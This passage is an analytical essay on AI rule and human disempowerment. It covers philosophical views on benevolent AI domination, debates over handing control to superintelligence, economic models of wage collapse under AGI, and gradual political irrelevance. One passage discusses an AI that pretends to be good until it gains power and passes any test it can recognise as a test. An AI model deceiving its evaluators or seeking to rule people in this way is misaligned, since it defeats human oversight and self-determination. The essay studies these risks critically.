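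People also aren't free from domination now. A woman whose boss can sack her for refusing to flirt with him is dominated, and so is her neighbour who dares not annoy his landlord. An AI that gave them both a good income and a home would free them from the boss and the landlord. It would have far more power over them than the boss or the landlord had, but they might reasonably feel freer. Pettit himself wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the kind of republic he recommends. Luck thinks this may be just a figure of speech, but it suggests that incorruptible rulers would be good at stopping people from dominating one another.

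Welfarists still have a reason to want an AI ruler that people can remove, because they may be wrong about whether it is good. Suppose life without the AI is worth 60 on some scale of wellbeing, life under a good AI is worth 100, and life under a bad one is worth 0. If there is a 90% chance that the AI is good, giving it permanent control is worth 90 on average, which beats 60. If people can take control back from a bad AI and return to 60, the average rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96.

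People might also misuse this veto and throw out a good AI. If they do so a fraction *m* of the time, each mistake costs 40, and the average becomes

96 − 0.9 × 40 × *m* = 96 − 36*m*.

Keeping the veto is better as long as *m* is below one sixth. If the AI is 99% likely to be good instead of 90%, the veto is worth keeping only if people would misuse it less than about 1.5% of the time. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people would notice a bad AI and that their veto would work on it. But it shows that a welfarist who becomes sure enough that the AI is good, and doubtful enough about voters, will give up the veto. Pettit's followers will still object, because they value non-domination.

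Luck gives a different reply to Sparrow, based on a comparison with God. A God with unlimited power could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. So if Sparrow's argument works, people should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people who want God to exist, including some who don't believe he does, to find this hard to accept. The comparison is of limited help with AI, because Luck uses a philosophical idea of God on which God is perfectly good as a matter of logic, while an AI's goodness would depend on how well its makers had done their job.

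Luck also compares two futures in which a friendly superintelligence gives people wonderful technology and they slowly become decadent. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity ends up destroying or dominating all sentient life. In the second, the AI prevents the war. Luck thinks the second is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people. He infers that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible without ruling out interference for the right reasons.

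The example is persuasive partly because Luck tells the reader that the AI is right. The people whose fleet it had just disabled would not have that assurance, and an AI with bad reasons for stopping them would presumably claim that its reasons were good. The example also doesn't support general rule by AI, since a power to prevent atrocities is much narrower than a power to run everything. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. He claims only that if it were, the lost freedom would not by itself make its existence bad.

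### Hinton's mother

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. This is more attractive than the picture of an owner with a pet, because a mother wants her child to flourish for the child's own sake, and babies often get their way.

A mother's relation to her baby is still benevolent rule, even though the baby can get her out of bed by crying. Crying works only because she cares. The baby has nothing she needs to live and no way to replace her, so if she stopped caring, she could ignore the crying.

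Some philosophers think this kind of domination is acceptable. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it entirely would deprive children of things they need more, including intimacy with their parents. She adds that child-rearing should involve as little domination as possible. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and he accepts that it may be right to dominate children for their own good but wrong to do the same to adults.

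Human mothers also don't have absolute power. Relatives, teachers and doctors may notice if a child is in trouble, and a court can take the child away. Nobody could do this to a superintelligence, except perhaps another superintelligence. Children also grow up. A daughter eventually gets a job and a vote and can move out, and her mother may depend on her in old age. For Hinton's proposal to lead to partnership, people would need some similar way to become independent of the AI. Otherwise they would always be as dependent as infants, however much the AI loved them.

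### Handing over control on purpose

The AI in joec's story took control without asking. Humans could instead invite a similar kind of rule by handing over control. The essay *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, November 2026) describes a handover as a vision in which humans give a godlike AI control of their future and live on comfortably in a civilization whose direction they no longer decide.

Some people expect permanent disempowerment without wanting it. Someone who builds AI at one of the big companies told Teslo that it was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everybody dying. Others are more positive, and a few would welcome humanity's replacement.

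The best-known defence of handover is *Against Against Handover*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He considers five versions, under the names Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. (Claude is the AI model that the company Anthropic makes.) The first four names come from human politics, and the institutions behind them leave people with very different vetoes:

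- Kemalism is the ideology of Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of his principles and several times removed elected governments. Under an AI in that role, people could decide ordinary policy but could not veto the guardian's principles.
- Voters can dismiss a president at the next election, and in the meantime legislatures and courts can block much of what a president does. An AI president would leave people those vetoes if it obeyed the results.
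- Members of a parliament check one another. If the members were AIs, that might protect people from a single bad one, but people would have a veto only if they chose the members or had to approve the laws.
- A night-watchman state protects people against force, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them. Under an AI watchman they could decide how to live, but they could not call off the watchman.

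In the version Alexander calls God, people keep no veto. He suggests telling the AI "please arrange the world as you see fit", but only after people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. Teslo, who quotes the suggestion, thinks Alexander favours this option.

Alexander also argues that the state is a service provider, and that there is nothing wrong in principle with automating a service. This has some force, since most people renewing a passport want it to arrive on time and don't much mind whether a clerk or a machine checked the photograph. Few would think they had lost their freedom if software calculated their taxes correctly.

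But a state also decides which services to provide, makes people pay for them, and can put people in prison. Customers of an ordinary business have some protection against bad service because they can take their money elsewhere. Citizens' nearest equivalent is the ability to change the government, which they would lose if they handed control to AI permanently. The analogy is therefore a good argument for letting AI do the state's work, but not for letting it do so irrevocably.

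Teslo calls *AI 2040*, a proposal from prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover. The order in which powers change hands is especially important in such a plan. A country might give its AI the tax office first, then the police, then the army, and finally the right to amend the constitution. A check at the final step might come too late for people to reverse the handover, because once the AI commanded the army, a vote to take back the tax office would succeed only if the AI chose to respect it.

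### Consent, self-determination and proof

Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity plays in this. Alexander's condition is that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but it isn't obvious who "our" includes. If it means a few hundred researchers, handover is hard for everyone else to distinguish from what happened to Seth.

A worldwide referendum would be better, but it would not solve the problem. If 60% voted in favour, the other 40% would live under a ruler they had tried to refuse, which is subjugation. People who lose an ordinary election accept the result partly because they can try again in a few years. Nobody could reverse the result of this referendum, including supporters who came to regret it and children born afterwards who never had a vote.

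Her second objection would apply even if everyone agreed and the AI were perfect. She struggles to see what democracy would mean once people no longer decide the world's direction, and she thinks the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes an unwelcome feeling he had both when he read Alexander's godlike version and when a friend used Claude to set a world record in *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never speedrun the game (played it for the fastest possible time) and spent a couple of days typing instructions. Nobody had dominated him, and he had got what he asked for. If people lose anything in such a case, it is doing things themselves, and even a veto over the AI would not restore that. A welfarist could count this loss too, if people's lives go worse when they have nothing difficult left to do.

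Teslo also asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. To see the difficulty, suppose its makers think there is a 90% chance that it is good and a 10% chance that it is only pretending until it gets power. They give it 1,000 tests, all of which a good AI would pass. If a pretender has a 1% chance of failing each test, it has about a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000. After a perfect score, the makers' estimate of the chance that the AI is pretending would fall from 10% to about 1 in 200,000.

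If the pretender can tell that it is being tested, however, it will pass every time, and the makers' doubt should remain at 10% whether they run 1,000 tests or a million. The situation people care about most, in which the AI truly has power over everybody, is also the hardest to fake well enough to fool a superintelligence. Better methods for reading an AI's motives from its internal workings might solve this problem. Until someone has such methods and good reason to trust them, Alexander's condition is not met, and his argument does not support an actual handover.

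It isn't clear how many people favour handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, and that support is even more common inside the AI companies. Williams calls the view mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has a lot of influence in AI safety. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay, so her figure is best treated as rough. It must also depend on what counts as support. One man told her that handover was not his preferred outcome but that he saw no other option, and he could be counted as a supporter or not.

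Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, which would not be surprising. Polls about AI in general are weaker evidence of this. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, mentions recent polls that found substantial concern about AI and the data centres that run it, but people may dislike data centres because of their electricity bills and have no opinion about handover.

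### Amodei's disavowal

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that executives at other companies had begun to criticize a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should give up *some* decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics said this would be a slippery slope to losing free will.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. As Castro reports, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. He wrote that AI should be subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he added that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. This is very close to Sparrow's position.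 The objection is to the kind of power involved, so it would apply even if the AI governed well.

Amodei distinguished governing society from automating particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. He did not favour unlimited automation either. A second 凤凰网 report, *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (2026), describes him as saying that AI that develops its own successors might advance faster than people can control it, so that process may need limits. He also thought that some uses of AI might have to slow down or pause to protect jobs, and that people may want to keep doing some things themselves even where AI does them better. He accused rival executives, several of whom had recently spoken up for human control, of sloganeering while selling products that automate as much as his.

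Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. Critics also worry about his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Zhou reads as describing a future in which loving, paternalistic AIs do everything essential and humans enjoy the benefits.

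*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a slide in a presentation from several years ago, which came to light during litigation, described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is hard to interpret. "Ruled by god" sounds like handing over control, but whoever owned the box would presumably control the god inside it, which is closer to Tegmark's enslaved god.

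Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that, as far as he knows, the denial is consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The slide was the closest thing to a counterexample he could find, and he doubts it went through full corporate approval. He also reports that Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has publicly taken the same line as Amodei, rejecting the claim that there is a silent consensus for handover.

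On this evidence, Amodei seems to oppose formal rule by AI. It is less clear whether his distinction between governing and automating would hold up. Suppose an AI drafts a country's budget, and the finance minister reads it and signs. In the first year she sends back a third of it. Ten years later the drafts are excellent, the officials who used to write budgets have retired, and she signs without changes because nobody in her ministry could produce an alternative. The AI now in effect sets the budget, although it has only ever automated a task and no one decided to let it govern.

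Competition could push companies and governments the same way. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who says that handing over control is easy to oppose in principle, but that in practice organizations that work with the machines tend to succeed and end up giving them more and more of themselves. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, an example of how far this can go inside a company. That is automation and not government, as Amodei would say. But if engineers could no longer understand or replace what Claude writes, they would have little real control over it.

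Lovely instead criticises Amodei's appeal to democracy. Nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, he writes, and people would not vote for it if they had the chance. His objection suggests that a commitment to democratic control is incomplete if it begins only after the AI exists, though it doesn't show that Amodei secretly favours handover. Mowshowitz doubts that the companies have any better plan, because the alternatives he knows of, other than not building superintelligence, seem to him worse or unstable.

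### Who can take control back

In a partnership, people keep the power to take decisions back from AI without its permission, while after a handover they can only ask for them back. How much work the AI does is a poor guide to which arrangement people are in, because AI might make most of the decisions on most days even in a partnership.

A legal right to take back control from an AI is not enough if people cannot manage without it. Suppose voters hold a referendum each year on whether to keep their AI government, and the AI has promised to leave if it loses. It also runs the hospitals and the power grid, and most people get their news from it. Even if it keeps its promise, the hospitals may stop working the night it leaves. Voters who know this will probably vote to keep it, and it will appear to have their consent. To have a real choice, they would need people or other machines that could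 run the hospitals without it, and reliable information from another source.

They would also need a way to make the AI leave if it broke its promise, which is the hardest part to arrange because the AI could out-plan everyone. Alexander's milder versions could be either partnership or benevolent rule. An AI president might be part of a partnership if voters could really remove it, but it would be a benevolent ruler if it merely permitted elections.

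## Economic irrelevance: when human work is no longer needed

People could lose their leverage without being conquered or handing over power if machines did their jobs for less money. Economists use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do all the work people can, including physical work through robots. A superintelligence that controlled capable robots would meet this definition.

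### The ceiling on wages

In a simple model, an economy's output is *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *K* is capital such as buildings and tools, *L* is hours of human work and *M* is hours of machine work. Adding *L* and *M* assumes that an hour of machine work is as good as an hour of human work. A person's wage therefore cannot exceed the cost of replacing them with machine work. If the machine costs $20 an hour, an employer will pay a person no more than $20 an hour. If the machine does ten human hours of work in one hour, that limit falls to $2.

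Suppose this cost falls from $20 to $0.50 an hour, and a woman who works 40 hours a week needs $3 an hour, or $120 a week, to pay for food and housing. She would earn about $20 a week. To earn $120 she would have to work about 240 hours a week, but a week has only 168. Plenty of employers would still hire her at 49 cents an hour, but the job would not support her.

Earlier machines did not have this effect, because they did some tasks and needed people for the rest. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an essay for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how land was the most valuable resource before industrialisation and human labour was not worth much. Living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold once machines and new technology made labour the scarce resource, but AGI could end that scarcity.

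### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

A common reply is that people will always have something to trade because of comparative advantage, the principle that led Henry Thompson's AI to buy zinc from slower human miners. The economist Noah Smith makes this case in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $2,000 of value if an AI uses it for electrical engineering, or $1,000 if the AI spends an hour seeing a patient. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but it produces $1,000 less there than in engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human.

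A doctor's $200 fee for an appointment depends on computing power being scarce. An AI would need a fifth of a unit of computing power to replace her for that appointment, and the same fifth could earn $400 in engineering, so no AI will undercut her. Now suppose chip factories make so much computing power that a unit earns only $2 in engineering. Replacing her then costs 40 cents. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and patients will hire her at 39 cents, but she can't live on that. Comparative advantage guarantees that she can trade, but it puts no lower limit on what she earns.

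Smith answers that abundant AI would make society richer and so raise the demand for AI, which would keep increasing the value of its other uses however many chips there were. That could happen, but a worker's pay depends on the value of the least valuable job still worth giving to AI, and that value will fall if chips multiply faster than profitable uses for them.

Smith doesn't claim that good jobs are certain, either. His argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, because human brains don't run on chips, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Horses lost out partly because the city land under their stables became worth more for other purposes. When Smith reposted his 2024 essay two years later, he added that laws should stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. On his account, good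 wages may therefore depend on legislation as well as trade.

### Restrepo: pay tied to computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where wages would end up in the long run. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He also assumes that doubling both computing power and human work would double output.

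Under these assumptions, if AI takes part in every kind of work, output settles at

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is all human skill, measured by the computing power needed to replicate it, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Human and machine work add together, as in *L* + *M*. A worker whose skill would take *h* units to replicate earns *A* × *h*. Neither number rises as the economy grows, so her pay levels off while total output keeps climbing.

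Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power of all human brains and *Q* is that of machines. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At the higher figure, ten billion people would together perform 10<sup>28</sup>. Labour would get half of all income if machines had as much computing power as people, and 1% if they had 99 times as much. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup> operations per second, which would make labour's share practically zero.

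He expects AI to take on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People might keep some work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. Comparative advantage would not preserve a share of the essential work for people. Their output would stand still while the AIs' output kept growing, and the economy would run short of whatever people made, so AI would have to make that too. Wages in the jobs left to people would not keep rising, because people would keep those jobs only while their labor cost less than the computing power needed to replace it.

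Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce as much as such workers did before AGI. A competitive market already puts workers where they add most to output, so they must be earning at least that much outside the zone.

The argument fails if the zone also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", though landlords would benefit more from this than their tenants.

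In *Discussion*, Neil Thompson (of MIT), Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply that the benefit to workers is "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with a world that has no automation, but today's workers live in a partly automated one, and going from there to full automation might leave them worse off. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to change the rules so that workers no longer receive the market value of their work.

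### Korinek and Suh: a rise, then a collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as the economy approaches full automation. It breaks jobs into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. The tasks complement one another, so when machines make some of them cheap, the tasks that only people can do become more valuable. This raises wages, but workers also crowd into the shrinking set of human tasks, which lowers them. Eventually so few of these tasks are left that some people have to compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour then earns no more than a unit of capital.

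In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines do a little over 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85% and are lowest when machines do 91% of tasks.

At their lowest, wages are exactly what they would have been without automation. This largely resolves the apparent disagreement with Restrepo. He compares wages after AGI with those in a world without automation, while Korinek and Suh's "collapse" is a fall from the peak. Both can be right, but someone who took out a mortgage near the peak will care mainly about the fall.

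The example holds capital fixed. In reality people save and invest, and the extra capital makes human work scarcer and better paid. What happens to wages depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation, as in Korinek and Suh's four simulations:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, as output grows about 2% a year |
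| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Even under business as usual, wages eventually fall if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource a 10% share of income, wages peak after about ten years, and human work stops being scarce after 25. Automating research, by contrast, can raise wages again after a collapse by speeding up technological progress. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, so their results don't show which is stronger.

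### Work that people want from other people

Customers may want a person even if a machine does the job better. If a robot waiter costs 50 cents an hour and diners will pay $15 an hour more for a human, a human waiter can earn up to $15.50 an hour. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the possibility that such "relational" work might stay scarce. Sport is probably the clearest case. Neil Thompson and colleagues point out that much of its value comes from human struggle and achievement, which computing power can't supply.

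Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive everywhere. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society might reserve for people. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even when machines could do everything. But keeping human judges may be hard to defend if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and people may be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

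Someone also has to pay for this human service. If 100 rich people each spend $60,000 a year on it, they can support 1,000 workers at $6,000 each, which is $3 an hour for 2,000 hours. The same spending wouldn't be enough to support 10,000 workers at that wage.

A government could instead slow automation across the whole economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, this can keep wages growing exponentially and lowers output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

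### Living on capital or transfers

Letting the machines work and sharing what they produce would be less wasteful. If full automation made an economy 50 times larger, 4% of its output would be twice what the whole economy used to produce.

Someone who needs $6,000 a year could live off $120,000 of shares that paid 5%, without working. But people who own nothing when wages collapse can no longer save for shares from their wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore include some policies that governments could start before that happens, such as public funds that invest in AI companies and schemes that give everyone a stake in them.

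Taxes would have to change as well. As labour's share of income approaches zero, so does the share of output that a tax on wages can raise. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing what people buy. This could later fail too if AI systems used most of the economy's resources for purposes that involved no human customer. Governments would then have to tax AI capital, and the more they took each year, the less would be left to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. To pay eight billion people $6,000 each a year, a 4% tax would need AI capital worth $1,200 trillion.

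AI companies are considering similar measures. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, though the company is less certain about the right answers in that case. All of these measures depend on governments remaining willing to pay people whose work they may no longer need.

Unemployed workers would also buy less. Imas asks in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* who will buy the extra output if wages collapse. If firms expect weak demand, they may invest less, and the economy could shrink. But owners could spend their profits on luxuries or more machines, and the economy might then keep growing even if most people no longer mattered to it as workers or customers.

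### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and pay for work has been about 60% of output for over a century. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take these figures to mean that today's economy is mainly people making things for other people. They describe two ways this could end.

In *relative disempowerment*, people may remain rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. Suppose they spend 90 in an economy that produces 100, and later spend 180 in one that produces 10,000. Their spending has doubled, but its share of output has fallen from 90% to 1.8%. Most businesses would then serve other purposes, such as building computing infrastructure for AI systems. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

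Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment through competition for land and energy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* models this with a standard formula,

*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* now includes the work of AIs, *W* is land, and *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. Take *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, and suppose AI multiplies work and capital by 100 while the amount of land stays the same. Output grows 63-fold and so do land rents, but the wage falls by 37%. An hour's pay now rents only 1% as much land as before. Even someone whose income had doubled could rent only about a thirtieth as much.

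Better technology could raise the wage again, but in this formula it would raise rents by the same proportion. It would help more if it let people grow food on less land. Meanwhile, other things might be almost free. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people who have endless entertainment in virtual worlds but struggle to afford necessities.

In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce again. Machines would remove this floor, since the lowest possible wage would then depend on how much energy an AI needs. According to Epoch AI's essay, technological progress may hold wages up for many years, but not forever, because even 1% annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The essay guesses that wages have a one-in-three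 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. It adds that people could still live well on other income.

Kulveit and colleagues' chart of collapsing wages was inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, so it isn't independent evidence that wages will collapse. Absolute disempowerment also requires more than low wages. Landowners would profit from the higher rents, and governments could reserve farmland or cap the electricity that data centres use. Smith thinks most governments would take steps like these before letting their citizens starve. AI systems could bid against people for land only if they had money of their own or controlled someone else's.

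### The labour market in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had not made human work unnecessary. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted. They say this could mean that the effects will stay small or that they have only just begun.

Their model compares three possible paths to 2030, without giving any of them a probability. Output ends up 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. In the most extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay would be roughly the same as without AI (45% of 132 is about 59, compared with 60% of 100), and almost all the gains would go to the owners of capital. White-collar employment falls by more than 20%, as Axios' *New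 research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports, and overall unemployment reaches nearly 12%.

Wages outside white-collar work end up 34% higher in this extreme path than they would have been without AI, but the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so the result offers little reassurance to an electrician. The model also leaves out the problem of who buys the output, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, so it could understate the damage from lost jobs.

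The three paths diverge almost entirely after 2027, so labour-market figures for 2026 are little help in telling which one the economy is on. Korinek and colleagues note that use of AI has grown rapidly, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who uses AI every day may be doing more work than before or may be about to lose her job to it. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median expectations of AI fit the middle path, in which white-collar employment falls by about 4% by 2030, but these are guesses.

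Occupations whose tasks AI can already do are a better place to look for replacement. Even there, Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages as mixed. A fall in the number of jobs may also not be due to AI. Call centres, for example, might cut jobs because of chatbots or because their clients have fewer customers. Data on what the people who left earned afterwards would help, since someone who finds a new job for less money isn't counted as unemployed.

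Figures on how many tasks AI completes need similar care. If AI agents finish half of the research tasks a company's staff give them, AI doesn't necessarily do half of the company's research, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and somebody has to find and redo the failures.

Extrapolating such figures in a straight line to full automation would also be a mistake. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are close to their peak when machines do 80% of tasks, so workers at that point would be earning more than ever before. High wages are therefore weak evidence against a coming wage collapse. Rapid progress in AI doesn't show that a collapse is close either, since the remaining tasks might be much harder to automate.

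Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in 2025 that automation might be slow. One of their examples was ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI then scored 16% and people averaged 62%. But by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Their other argument, about cost, does not depend on the score. They cite an analysis which found that, for jobs computer vision could already do, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

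The cost of an hour of unsupervised machine work in each occupation would help show whether the wage ceiling is starting to matter. If a person still has to check an AI's work, that person's pay is part of the cost of replacing a worker, so a low price for the AI alone doesn't show that the ceiling is low.

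## Political irrelevance: when governments no longer need their people

Workers replaced by machines may still have votes, but how much those votes protect them depends on why governments do what voters want. Governments do so partly because of laws and habits, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight, all of which people can refuse to do. If governments stop needing them, people could become politically irrelevant even if they can still vote.

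### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues, whose *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, make a wider argument about institutions in general. It has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large institutions serve people's interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions run on human work and thought.
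3. Institutions that rely on AI instead will serve people less well.
4. Companies and governments will switch to AI anyway, because it will outperform people and pursue its instructions more ruthlessly.
5. When one institution stops serving people, others may follow, since rich companies, for example, have often influenced governments.
6. People could therefore lose power permanently and, in the extreme case, die out.

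This argument doesn't require an AI to want power or deceive anyone. Suppose a company's directors let an AI set strategy because competitors that did so were growing faster. Years later they overrule it, the share price collapses, and they go back to its plan. The AI has obeyed every instruction, but the directors can no longer overrule it without badly damaging the company. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that getting each AI to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

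The first step is open to doubt. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. The argument can still hold if institutions would serve people even worse once they stopped depending on them. But a public that already loses most of these disputes may be less able to stop the process than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

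The process could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, points out that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. A columnist who accepts most of an AI's suggestions might publish three times as much as a rival who writes alone. Readers would see more of the AI's opinions and less of what either columnist thinks. The study warns that such teams might win because they are efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well, though it does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself.

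### What states need people for

A government that wants to close an opposition newspaper needs officials to draft the order and police to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or leak the plan. It also needs money, which in most countries comes largely from taxing what people earn and buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence on people. AI companies would pay the taxes, AI systems would do the paperwork, and machines would do the policing and fighting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the thesis and describes the state it predicts as "effective, yet lacking mechanisms of democratic participation and governance".

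Governments might take each step for good reasons. An AI that decides disability claims in a day instead of six months helps the people waiting for the money.

Sahoo (2026) suggests in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that short-sighted politics could also drive the change. The public becomes outraged about some issues and ignores others, which makes human debate look like a poor way to make decisions. Officials therefore delegate more to AI, people get less practice at making decisions, and eventually they cannot challenge the AI's decisions. This chain of events is possible, but some of its links could break. Airline pilots, for instance, rely on autopilots but still practise flying by hand. A government could require its officials to practise making decisions themselves, if it were willing to pay for work that an AI could do faster.

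### What happens to culture

Until recently, people wrote every song, sermon and news report, and these spread only if other people wanted to repeat them. People could therefore influence their culture just by ignoring what they disliked. AI can now write songs and news, and AI systems, rather than people, may increasingly read, select and pass them on.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would change what people want. Suppose a media company uses AI to make 10,000 versions of a programme and keeps whichever holds viewers longest. If frightening versions work best, viewers will see more of them and may start voting for whoever promises protection, even though nobody at the company was trying to affect an election. An AI that knew each viewer well could influence them more.

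### How each failure makes the others worse

At present, people can use one institution against another. If a company poisons a river, newspapers can report it and voters can demand a law. Workers can strike if a government abuses its power, but all these defences could fail together.

People might start to lose political power once taxes on wages no longer raise enough money. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects the government to make a deal with AI companies in which they pay more tax and gain power over how the government spends it. Workers replaced by AI would no longer be able to strike, but Carvalho adds that the AI companies could harm a whole country by withholding their AI, much as a national strike would.

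A government in this position would find it hard to regulate AI companies, including any that owned news services. Those services could distract people or turn their anger on one another, so voters would put less pressure on the government. It could then spend less on people's incomes and education, which would make them even weaker. Trouble could also start with the government itself, if it used AI to watch its critics and then rewrote the tax laws to favor its friends.

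### A country where elections decide little

Imagine a country with honest elections and high turnout. A new government has promised to raise everyone's basic income by a third. Its AI advisers correctly forecast that the AI companies that pay 80% of the country's taxes would respond by moving their computers abroad. The finance minister asks for other plans and receives eleven, none of which would upset the companies. She chooses one that raises the basic income by 2%. Nobody has cheated or threatened her. The opposition wins the next election on the same promise and receives the same forecast.

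Voters in this country still decide many things, like the school holidays and whether to build a new concert hall, but they cannot get a result the companies strongly oppose. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone. The loss might not be permanent here, since several countries could agree on a common tax rate so that the companies had nowhere cheaper to go.

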